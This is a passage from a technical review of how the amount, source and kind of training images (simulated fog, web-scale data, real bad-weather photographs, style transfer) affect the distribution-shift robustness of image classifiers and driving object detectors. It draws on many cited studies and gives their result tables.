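|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.203 |
| Clear | 100% | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.249 |
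| Single-density fog | 10% | 0.234 | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| Single-density fog | 100% | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.305 |
| Mixed-density fog | 10% | 0.249 | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Mixed-density fog | 100% | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.312 |

The detector scored 0.254 on the mixed-density test when trained on 27,000 images in mixed fog and 0.249 when trained on 270,000 clear images. The difference is within the variation between seeds, so one foggy image was worth about ten clear ones on this test. The ratio depends on the detector. YOLOX-S scored 0.210 when trained on 10 percent of the images, all in mixed fog. That is between its scores with 50 and 75 percent of the clear images, so one foggy image was worth about six clear ones for that network.

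On the mixed-density test, the detector trained on the full clear set scores 6.3 points lower than the one trained on the full mixed-fog set. A straight line on a logarithmic axis through the first and last clear-trained scores suggests that closing this gap with clear images would take about six million of them, or 23 times the present set. A line through the scores at 25 and 100 percent gives 2.6 million, less than ten times the present set. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the measurements, and neither allows for a curve that flattens, so they are useful mainly as a sign that the number is in the millions.

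Training on foggy images lowered the detector's score in clear weather. At full size, the mixed-fog detector scored 6.3 points higher than the clear-trained one in mixed fog but 2.7 points lower on clear images. If we average the two scores by how often each kind of weather occurs, the mixed-fog detector does better only where more than about 30 percent of the images are foggy, which is true of few places. The loss in clear weather was much larger with 10 percent of the data. The detector trained on that smaller mixed-fog set matched the one trained on the full clear set in fog, but scored 8.6 points lower in clear weather.

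None of the three training sets combined clear and foggy images, although anyone building a detector for the road would probably use both. A mixed set might keep most of both gains. Testing mixed sets would also show how small a fraction of foggy images is enough, which would be more useful to know than how many images from one unmixed set are worth one from another.

### Whether mixed densities save a quarter of the images

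The study's main claim is that 75 percent of the images in mixed fog densities do about as well as 100 percent in a single density, which would save a quarter of the synthetic training data. The separate tests do not support the stronger reading that the smaller, more varied set is better.

| Detector | Test images | 75% mixed-density | 100% single-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Clear | 0.298 | 0.293 |
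| Faster R-CNN | Single-density fog | 0.311 | 0.319 |
| Faster R-CNN | Mixed-density fog | 0.303 | 0.305 |
| YOLOX-S | Clear | 0.240 | 0.244 |
| YOLOX-S | Single-density fog | 0.263 | 0.262 |

For Faster R-CNN, the smaller mixed set does better only on clear images. In single-density fog it scores 0.85 points lower, which is a significant difference in the researchers' own test (p = 0.036). The difference in mixed-density fog is not significant, nor is the difference for YOLOX-S on either fog test. But with three seeds per setting, the test can miss differences large enough to matter, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two training sets are equivalent.

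With YOLOX-S, the smaller mixed set's tiny lead in single-density fog comes entirely from cyclists. The set was 1.8 points behind on vehicles and 0.4 behind on pedestrians, but 2.4 ahead on cyclists. It also beat the full mixed set on this test, which is hard to explain except by chance.

With all 270,000 images, training on mixed instead of single-density fog left Faster R-CNN's score in single-density fog unchanged and raised it by 0.7 points in mixed fog and 1.5 points in clear weather. Varying the density is therefore worthwhile, since it did no harm and the simulator produces any density equally easily. Interpolation between the measured sizes suggests that the mixed set needs roughly 80 percent of the images to match the full single-density set in mixed fog, about two thirds in clear weather, and all of them in single-density fog. The average saving across the three tests is less than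 a fifth of the images.

Most of the benefit came from having any fog in the training images. With the smallest training set, going from clear images to a single fog density raised Faster R-CNN's score in mixed fog by 4.3 points, and going from one density to five added another 0.9.

### Which density to train on

A single fog density, with a visibility of 150 metres, may have done so well because it lies in the middle of the tested range. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, Chaar and Weidl (2026) applied the same fog formula to 8,100 Waymo training images. They trained YOLOv12m, a recent detector, once on clear images and once at each of four densities. They tested each of the five models on clear images and at all four densities, measuring AP50 for objects within 100 metres. The table gives the visibilities implied by their values of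 β, but these visibilities depend on distance estimates from a network built for a different camera.

| Training images | Clear test | 100 m | 50 m | 33 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.424 | 0.338 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| 100 m visibility | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.267 |
| 50 m visibility | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.358 | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| 33 m visibility | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.347 | 0.324 | 0.295 |
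| 25 m visibility | 0.268 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.265 |

The clear-trained model kept 80 percent of its score at a visibility of 100 metres but only 33 percent at 25 metres, so a retained share for fog is hard to interpret without the fog's density. The steady 79 percent in the larger experiment comes from one moderately dense fog, and nobody has tested whether the share would be as steady at 25 metres.

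Training in the lightest fog lowered the score by 1.7 points in clear weather and raised it by 6 to 13 points in fog. Training in the densest fog worked poorly in every test condition. Even on test images of the same density, that model did worse than the models trained at 33 and 50 metres, and no better than the one trained at 100. The contrast calculation suggests this is because many of the training boxes surround nothing a network could learn from. At a visibility of 25 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps only 0.25 percent of its contrast. Images in lighter fog still show what a faint, distant car looks like.

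Training on fog improved recall in the densest fog, and the training fog did not have to match that density exactly. Recall was 0.076 with clear training and 0.232 with matched training, while the model trained at 100 metres reached 0.225 and the one trained at 33 metres reached 0.254. Chaar and Weidl stress the gain from matched training and present their results as a case for separate models for separate densities. They did not train a model on all densities together, so their figures don't show whether one such model could replace the five.

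### The same detectors in real fog

So far, both the training and the test images contained fog from the same simulator. The larger experiment also included a test on 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, a driving dataset recorded in a different region with a different camera. The fully trained Faster R-CNN models went into this test without seeing any of its images beforehand:

| Training images | mAP in real fog |
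|---|---|
| Clear | 0.065 |
| Single-density simulated fog | 0.063 |
| Mixed-density simulated fog | 0.059 |

The advantage of five to six points in simulated fog had disappeared, and the order had reversed. The differences between the three are larger than the variation between seeds, but that variation doesn't include the effect of which real images happened to be in a set with only 3,362 boxes. It is therefore safer to conclude that simulated fog brought no benefit than that it did harm. The older simulated dataset did no better, with a score of 0.060 whether the detector was trained on its foggy images or on the clear originals.

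Fog is probably not the main reason all these scores are so low. The place, the camera and the labelling also changed, and separating their effects from fog's would require a score on clear images from the same dataset. When nearly everything else about the images is unfamiliar, even an improvement in handling fog might barely raise the scores.

The simulation also has weaknesses. The researchers point to errors in the estimated distances and suggest that simulating a wider range of fog densities may also produce a wider range of unrealistic images. The simulated images keep the sharp shadows of a sunny day, which real fog softens. The formula also weakens the noise in the original photograph along with everything else, whereas a real camera adds sensor noise after the fog has weakened the contrast. A distant car in simulated fog is therefore faint but has unusually little noise. A detector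 may learn to rely on such faint outlines, which noise could hide on a real foggy road, but nobody has tested how much this matters.

A small number of real images from the right place and camera improved the result far more than the 270,000 simulated ones. The researchers used about 70 percent of the real foggy images, roughly 800, for training and split the rest equally between tuning and testing. Faster R-CNN, starting from COCO weights and trained only on these 800 or so images, reached 0.255. The comparison with 0.065 is rough because this test used only part of the real images, but a fourfold difference leaves little doubt that the real images helped more than the whole Waymo set alone.

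Simulated fog might still help as preparation for real fog. In a first trial with foggy versions of KITTI, the researchers trained on simulated images and then fine-tuned on real ones. The average score rose from 0.255 without simulated fog to 0.259 with a single fog density and 0.272 with mixed densities. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers called this preparation "consistently beneficial". In the current version, they are more cautious and note that the results of the different simulated sets overlap. The standard deviations were 0.011 and 0.014, so the single-density gain in particular could easily be chance.

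At the default learning rate, the models trained on Waymo fog did worse after fine-tuning than the detector trained only on real fog. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, and the default may have kept the network too close to what it had learned from simulated fog. With a rate ten times as high, the fine-tuned models scored up to 1.2 points higher than that detector.

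That gain is about as large as one standard deviation in the KITTI trial, and according to the earlier version, the learning-rate comparisons were run with a single seed. The real test set has only about 170 images and perhaps 500 boxes, few of which are likely to be cyclists, so a handful of detections could noticeably change the average over three classes. The higher learning rate seems to have removed the harm done by the default one, but it is still unclear whether 270,000 simulated images add anything to 800 real ones.

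## When more images raise robustness and when they only raise accuracy

In the fog experiment, training on ten times as many clear images raised the detector's score in fog, but that score remained the same fraction of its score on clear images. Researchers have studied this pattern more thoroughly in image classifiers, which need less compute to train and exist in the thousands. In most of their tests, adding images of the kind already in the training set raises accuracy under a distribution shift only as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts. Adding images of another kind sometimes raises it further. All the experiments below use classifiers, so the effect sizes do not apply directly to detectors.

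### The accuracy line

The baseline for effective robustness is a straight line through the results of many classifiers. Researchers usually stretch the axes with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit the line by least squares:

logit(acc₂) = w × logit(acc₁) + b

As before, acc₁ is ordinary accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under the shift; w and b are the slope and height of the line. With invented but realistic values of w = 1 and b = −0.6, the line gives these predictions:

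| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the shift | Loss | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 15 points | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 13 points | 83% |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 7 points | 92% |

All three classifiers lie on the line, so each has zero effective robustness, even though the share of accuracy they retain rises from 75 to 92 percent. At low scores, this share hardly changes along such a line, so the constant share in the fog experiment is consistent with such a line.

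The line can fit the data closely. For the 78 standard classifiers in Taori and colleagues' study, r² (the fraction of the variation that the line accounts for) rounds to 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test set. It is 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds, and 0.83 on one set of video frames.

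In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models and several other kinds of image. They found an r² of 0.98 for satellite images from later years and 0.99 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same lines as neural networks. Miller, Taori and colleagues also cite concurrent work that found similar trends in object detection.

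### More images of the same kind

If classifiers stay on the same line as the training set grows, extra images raise their accuracy but leave their effective robustness unchanged. Taori and colleagues tested this by cutting the ImageNet training set by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, down to about 40,000 images. Each cut lowered accuracy on both the ordinary test set and ImageNetV2, but the classifiers stayed on the line.

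They also cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125, and tested every model on the same 125 classes. Again, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. Miller and colleagues found the same for random subsets of 1 to 80 percent of CIFAR-10, and in tests with satellite images and artificial fog. Longer training and different network settings also changed accuracy without changing effective robustness.

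Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. Suppose that images are points in a space with d dimensions and belong to two classes. The points scatter with spread σ around a centre, which is μ for one class and −μ for the other. A classifier that separates them with a flat boundary, described by a list of weights θ, has the accuracy

acc₁ = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a shift replace μ by αμ + βΔ and σ by γσ. The factor α brings the classes closer together or moves them apart, γ changes their spread, and Δ is a random direction. The accuracy becomes

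acc₂ = Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) )

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.003, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes and

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

This is a straight line on axes transformed by Φ⁻¹, which Miller and colleagues use instead of the logit. Its slope, α/γ, depends only on the shift, so more training images can improve θ and raise both accuracies without changing the slope. A classifier needs weights that fit Δ to rise above the line, and it can learn them only from data that contain some information about the shift. Photographs are far more complicated than two clouds of points, so the model provides only a possible explanation.

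Taori and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their subset tests. They only removed images or classes at random, whereas people who build larger datasets usually draw on new sources. They also never tested a dataset larger than ImageNet. Extra images may start to improve effective robustness only once ordinary accuracy has nearly stopped rising.

### Where the line breaks

Ordinary accuracy is a much weaker predictor of robustness under some shifts. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95 percent ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The spread remained large even when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong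 data augmentation, which alters training images at random, considerably narrowed the spread but did not eliminate it. In a case like this, a gain in ordinary accuracy from more images does little to predict how the model will perform elsewhere.

Image noise is another exception. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, r² fell to 0.44. Plain noise is equally strong in every direction of the image space, while photographs vary much more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others. Two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy may rely on different directions, so the noise may reduce their accuracy by different amounts. When the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs, r² rose back to 0.93, which supports this explanation.

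On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy in artificial fog almost perfectly but predicts accuracy under noise poorly, so a test in fog won't show dataset planners how well a model handles a noisy sensor. The difference may be smaller for larger photographs, because the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under most corruptions was closer to linear on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

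### Pretraining on images from elsewhere

Pretraining adds images that differ from those of the final task, so it could supply information about a shift that the task's own images lack. Miller and colleagues compared classifiers trained from random weights with others pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained classifiers were more accurate in every test, but on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, both groups fell on the same line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on shifted images, with the pretrained classifiers higher up.

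Models pretrained on ImageNet departed from the linear trend between original and shifted test accuracy on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The shifted test uses cameras at new locations. Miller and colleagues suggest that this happened because each wildlife camera photographs animals from a fixed position, while ImageNet includes photographs of them from many positions. Satellite images are always taken from above, so more varied viewpoints would help little with them. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

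Other researchers pretrained networks on ImageNet subsets of different sizes, then fine-tuned them on the same 129,809 wildlife photographs from iWildCam. Larger subsets led to higher effective robustness. When the total was fixed at 300,000 pretraining images, it made no difference whether the set had four times as many classes or four times as many images per class.

This result is compatible with the subset tests of Taori and colleagues, though it seems to contradict them, because the two experiments measured ordinary accuracy on different kinds of pictures. Both added ImageNet photographs. Taori and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet photographs, so an improvement appeared in both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. The pretraining experiment measured ordinary accuracy on pictures from the wildlife cameras. What a network learns from more varied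 viewpoints may help little with cameras it was trained on and a lot with new ones.

The benefit of pretraining depends on the target. When the same researchers trained networks on one style of picture, such as drawings, paintings or photographs, and tested them on another, ImageNet pretraining left effective robustness unchanged for most pairs of styles. The clear exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. For that pair, pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet images gave no gain over starting from random weights, 25,000 to 150,000 images gave roughly the same modest gain, and the full set gave a much larger one. The labels also mattered, since merging the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 232 broader ones removed nearly all of the benefit.

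### Training on hundreds of millions of images

Models trained on far more data than ImageNet contains are the main ones that Taori and colleagues found above the line for ImageNetV2, but the gains are small and irregular:

| Model | Training images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | ImageNet with 11,000 classes | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 points |
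| EfficientNet-L2 | JFT-300M, with self-training | +1.1 points |
| ResNet101 | JFT-300M | −0.23 points |

ResNet101 had about 300 times as many training images as a standard ImageNet model and gained no robustness. EfficientNet-L2 used the same image collection and gained about a point, but it has a different architecture and learned partly from labels that another network produced. The largest gain came from a version of ImageNet with more classes, which has far fewer images than either web collection. These four models differ in too many ways to show what caused the gains, but they show that a huge training set is not enough by itself.

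The same kind of data can help much more against corruptions. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) compared two copies of one network, one trained only on ImageNet and the other trained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy, hashtag-like labels before fine-tuning on ImageNet. He tested both on ImageNet-C, the classifier benchmark that COCO-C follows. Its corruption error is the classifier's error on corrupted images as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network. Relative corruption error counts only the extra errors that corruption causes, again as a percentage of AlexNet's.

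| Network | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, small | ImageNet | 79.3% | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, small | Instagram, then ImageNet | 82.2% | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, largest | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.4% | 45.7 | 61.8 |

The Instagram images raised the small network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points and cut its relative corruption error by 25.5. Moving to the largest network, with the same Instagram data, raised ordinary accuracy by a similar 3.2 points but cut the relative error by only 3.8. The Instagram images therefore seem to have improved robustness to corruptions by more than the gain in ordinary accuracy would explain.

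This comparison holds the architecture fixed, which is rare at such a scale, but it changes the number of images, their source and the length of training. Many web photographs are probably blurred, dark or heavily compressed, and the network may have learned to handle corruption from those. Orhan did not test subsets of the Instagram collection, so we cannot tell whether a tenth of it would have done nearly as well.

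He also found that even with the extra images, the network relied on shape much less than people do. On test pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, the small network's preference for shape rose from 26 to 39 percent, while people go by shape 96 percent of the time.

### Whether CLIP is robust because of its data

CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learns to match images with their captions, was trained on 400 million pairs from the web. It can classify images without training on ImageNet by comparing each image with a short text for every class. On ImageNetV2 it loses about 6 points of accuracy, while most models trained on ImageNet lose 12. CLIP differs from those models in the size of its training set, the source of the images, the use of captions, the text prompts and the training objective, and any of these could explain the smaller loss.

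In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model to match these images with their text and another to predict the images' class labels. Both models followed roughly the same accuracy line, well below CLIP's, so captions alone did not make the model more robust.

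Fang and colleagues next removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They took a network that had learned from the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 percent on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for a full CLIP model. Both models kept about 53 percent of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, and their effective robustness was similar.

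The wording of the prompts did not explain CLIP's advantage either. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier less accurate. Mixing its answers with random guesses had the same effect, because guessing works equally badly on every test set. Fang and colleagues tried several training objectives similar to CLIP's on ImageNet images and found that they produced little or no effective robustness. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kind of images in its training set.

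The weakest step in their argument is ruling out the number of images. They relied on subset tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which stop at about 1.2 million images, while CLIP used 400 million. The researchers who varied the pretraining images for iWildCam later narrowed this gap by training one CLIP architecture on 10, 50 and 100 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, with the same total amount of training for each run. On both ImageNetV2 and a set of sketches, models trained on all three sizes fell on roughly the same line, which was much higher than the line for models trained on ImageNet. Within that range, robustness depended on the source of the images rather than their number, although the researchers suspect that a larger difference in size might still have an effect.

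### Ordinary accuracy on two test sets

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that ImageNet accuracy is an unfair baseline for a model that never trained on ImageNet. Suppose one classifier trained on ImageNet and another on web images. Each scores 70 percent on test images from its own source, 50 percent on those from the other source, and 50 percent on sketches. With ImageNet as the ordinary test set, the web model looks more robust, because it matches the ImageNet model on sketches despite scoring 20 points lower on ImageNet. The ranking reverses if web images are the ordinary test set.

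Shi and colleagues found this reversal in practice. On ImageNetV2, models trained on YFCC lay mostly above the line of the ImageNet models when they used ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, and mostly below it when they used accuracy on held-out YFCC images. Their solution is to use both accuracies at once:

1. Train many classifiers on dataset A, on dataset B, on random subsets of each, and on mixtures of the two.
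2. Set aside ordinary test images from both sources. Web images have no class labels, so obtain labels by searching the captions for ImageNet class names.
3. Keep only the classes that occur in all the test sets, and measure every model on A's test images, on B's, and on the shifted images.
4. Apply the logit to all three accuracies and fit a plane by least squares.
5. Subtract the accuracy that the plane predicts from the accuracy that a model actually reaches under the shift.

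The plane replaces the line as the baseline:

β(x, y) = logit⁻¹( w_x logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b )

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ordinary test sets, and w_x, w_y and b come from the fit. In the invented example, equal weights for x and y would give both models the same prediction, so neither would count as more robust.

With this baseline, the apparent advantage of web data almost disappeared. The next table gives average effective robustness over four shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, sketches, and artistic versions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings and sculptures.

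| Models | ImageNet accuracy only | Both ordinary accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | +2.59 points | +0.77 points |
| Trained on LAION | +5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| Trained on ImageNet (in the comparison with LAION) | −5.05 points | −0.02 points |

The plane also predicts accuracy much better than the line does. For the artistic versions, r² rose from 0.22 to 0.98 in the comparison between ImageNet and LAION. Adding a variable always improves a fit somewhat, so the results for models left out of the fit are better evidence. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. But these models still did 7.5 points better than predicted on the artistic versions, and some models made by combining weights from before and after fine-tuning did 4.7 points better than predicted on average.

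Fang et al. and Shi et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that a model trained on web images does better on sketches than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, and neither finds that captions or a special training method make a model robust. They disagree about whether to call the better performance on sketches robustness or simply accuracy on a wider range of images.

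The gains favour the second description. Measured against ImageNet accuracy alone, the LAION models gained 8.7 points on sketches and 9.5 on artistic versions, but only 1.4 on ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs. We would expect this if the web collection includes many drawings and paintings. Shi and colleagues note that such test sets may no longer be a real shift for models with very broad training data.

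The web model is still the better choice for classifying sketches, since its advantage there is just as useful whether it is called robustness or accuracy. The new baseline mainly helps people avoid expecting the same advantage in conditions that the web images do not cover. Its use is limited because it requires test images from every model's training source, and OpenAI has not released the original CLIP's training images.

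### Adding new sources on a small budget

The gains from web data do not necessarily require hundreds of millions of images. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a 50-layer ResNet to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, using from about 120,000 to 2.4 million images. Their main measure, average robustness, is the plain average of a model's accuracy on four shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, sketches, artistic versions, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong. Unlike effective robustness, this average does not correct for ordinary accuracy.

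| Training set size | Image sources | Ordinary accuracy | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 2× | plus OpenImages | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 4× | ImageNet plus LAION | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 10× | Mixed sources | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 20× | Mixed sources plus YFCC | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 10× | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Average robustness rose by nine points with the first doubling of the training set and by about five with the last. With the largest training set, the network was about as accurate and as robust as a CLIP model that had a similar image network and was trained on 400 million images. The comparison covers only 100 classes, though, and CLIP can recognise many more.

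From the 2× set to the 10× set, ordinary accuracy barely changed while average robustness rose by more than 14 points. Unlike in the subset tests on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy alone cannot explain the increase. The likely reason is that each larger set also added images from new sources. Shi and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the ordinary test images all resemble ImageNet and so may not measure much of what the network learned from the other sources.

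The training set in the last row of the table is also about ten times the size of the smallest set, but all its images come from ImageNet. The network trained on it had the highest ordinary accuracy but an average robustness of only 0.51, 15 points below the network trained on the mixed set of the same size. The variety of sources may not explain the whole difference, because the mixed set also has many more images of the 100 classes in the test. The full ImageNet set has ten times as many classes as the smallest set, but no more images of those 100. A fair comparison would need ten times as many ImageNet-style photographs of the same 100 classes, and Feuer and colleagues did not have such a set.

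The study trained every network for 256 epochs, so the one with 20 times as many images also went through about 20 times as many training steps. The results are strong evidence that a few million images from several sources can substantially improve robustness, but they don't separate the effect of using several sources from the effects of having more images or training longer.

### Comparing finished models

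Another approach is to compare existing models and look for a trend. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images in six ways, including colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, the ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic versions. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong after the change. Despite the name, most of the changes were fixed or random, not tailored to a particular model. Where they had no matching originals, they estimated the rate as the relative drop in accuracy.

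On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of network weights. Larger networks usually come with larger training sets, however, and the two sizes had a correlation of 0.59 across the 36 models. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they obtained

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(weights)

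The estimated effect of data shrank to about half a point per tenfold increase. Between the smallest and largest training sets in the comparison, the simple trend predicts a fall of 13 points, while the joint formula predicts a fall of only two. The comparison has just 36 models, and the two quantities tend to rise together, so neither figure reliably estimates how extra images would affect a fixed network.

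The most robust model was the largest DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images. It had an attack success rate of 10.3 percent after training on 142 million selected images. SigLIP2, trained on captioned web images, nearly matched it with about the same number of weights but roughly 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection can matter more than volume. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in training method and image resolution, and nobody in this comparison tested the effect of selection by training DINOv2 on 142 million unselected images.

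Differences between architectures can hide an effect of data or be mistaken for one. In Feuer and colleagues' experiments, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) reached an average robustness of 0.46 with the 10× mixed set, while the ResNet reached 0.51 with 2×. Comparing only these two models would suggest that using five times as many images reduced robustness. Correcting for the number of weights would not help, because it is nearly the same in both models.

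Comparisons of the CLIP models in Zimmerli and colleagues' collection are more useful because several of the models share an architecture. Among models with the same architecture, those with larger training sets were almost always more robust. However, their images also came from different datasets with different filters, so the number of images was not the only difference between them.

A more recent comparison, *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026), measures how well 20 pretrained classifiers from seven architecture families handle smaller images. It tests whether ordinary accuracy, number of weights or architecture explains the differences. It can help someone choose among existing networks, but because it does not vary the training data, it cannot help them decide how many images to collect.

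To separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their variety, researchers would have to train one architecture on every combination of several set sizes and several numbers of sources, with the same number of training steps in each run. A university laboratory could do this for 100 classes, since Feuer and colleagues trained more than 25 models on sets of this kind. The same experiment would cost more for detectors, mainly because every added image needs bounding boxes.

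## Adding images of bad weather and noise

Most of the classifier studies added images from new sources without targeting a particular condition. A team that knows its cars will drive in fog can add foggy images to the training set, so the detector learns how a car looks at low contrast. These images carry information about the shift, so they can lift a model above the accuracy line. But a good score in fog is then weak evidence that the model can handle snow or a noisy sensor.

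Training images of bad weather or noise can come from four sources, which differ mainly in where the bounding boxes come from. The first is real photographs of bad weather, which people have to collect and draw boxes on. The second is ordinary photographs with computed corruptions, which reuse the existing boxes. The third is an image generator, which removes the need to photograph bad weather but produces images without boxes. The fourth is unlabelled images from the target setting, on which a trained detector draws the boxes.

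### Real photographs of bad weather

*XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 10,010 real traffic images in seven conditions: rain, snow, fog, haze or dust, flooding, tornadoes and wildfire. The images come from public web platforms and dashboard cameras, and contain 42,924 bounding boxes in six classes. Annotators boxed only objects they could confidently recognise, so a detector does not have to learn from boxes around invisible cars, as it does with simulated fog.

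Chen and colleagues trained detectors on 6,206 of these images and tested the detectors zero-shot on three other datasets. RTTS contains 4,322 real hazy images from China, DAWN contains 1,000 web images of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, and WEDGE contains generated images. The scores are AP50 averaged over classes (mAP50).

| Test set | Published baseline | Best detector trained on XWOD | Range over six detectors |
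|---|---|---|---|
| RTTS | 40.4 | 63.0 | 54.6–63.0 |
| DAWN | 32.8 | 59.9 | 50.6–59.9 |
| WEDGE | 45.4 | 61.1 | 53.9–61.1 |

The gains of 23 points on RTTS and 27 on DAWN do not measure the value of bad-weather images. The baseline scores come from earlier publications, which used a "standard" detector for RTTS and an ensemble of several for DAWN. Chen and colleagues do not state what data those detectors were trained on, and they warn that the baselines differ in architecture, training data and test protocol. They also did not control for the size of the training set. To isolate the effect of the weather, they would have to train the same detector on 6,206 clear street images and run the same tests. They report no scores on clear images, so any loss of accuracy in ordinary conditions is unknown.

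The test sets also differ a lot in difficulty. YOLOv11m, one of the six detectors, scored 23.5 in fog and 29.9 in haze or dust on XWOD's test images, but 54.6 on the hazy images of RTTS. The number of images per condition explains little of the variation within XWOD. YOLOv11m scored 42.9 on flooding, which makes up half of the dataset, compared with 69.0 on tornadoes (12 percent of the images) and 17.9 on wildfire (10 percent). A tornado may be far behind cars that are in clear air, while smoke often covers the cars.

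A better-controlled comparison gives much smaller gains. In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues trained one detector, YOLOv5l, on the ordinary images of BDD100K, then repeated the training with different bad-weather images added. They tested in clear weather on a Udacity dataset and in bad weather on DAWN.

| Added images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
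|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 |
| Real bad weather | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.509 |
| Weather computed by formula | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Weather added by an image-translation network | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| Weather added by style transfer | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.498 |

The detector trained with real bad-weather images scored highest of the five in fog and snow but lowest in rain. Its average over the three conditions is 0.502, against 0.504 with no added images, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that the real images worked best. DAWN has only about 250 images per condition, and each detector was trained once, so gaps of one or two points could be chance. The added images were also probably a small share of the training set. Each synthetic set contributed roughly 1,000 images per condition, probably alongside tens of thousands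 of ordinary ones, and the paper does not give the number of real bad-weather images. None of the additions lowered the clear-weather score by more than 0.2 points.

### Computed corruptions and repainted photographs

A program can alter every image in a training set without any new labelling. Michaelis and colleagues did this with style transfer, which repaints a photograph with the textures of a painting but keeps the outlines of objects. They wanted the network to rely less on texture, which noise and blur easily destroy. Training only on repainted images lowered COCO scores, so their better method keeps the original images and adds one repainted copy of each, which doubles the training set.

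| Test | Ordinary score, before → after | Score under shift, before → after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | 80.5 → 80.4 | 48.6 → 56.2 | 24% |
| COCO-C | 36.3 → 34.6 | 18.2 → 20.4 | 12% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 → 36.3 | 12.2 → 17.2 | 21% |
| Cityscapes, dense computed fog | 36.4 → 36.3 | 18.7 → 26.2 | 42% |
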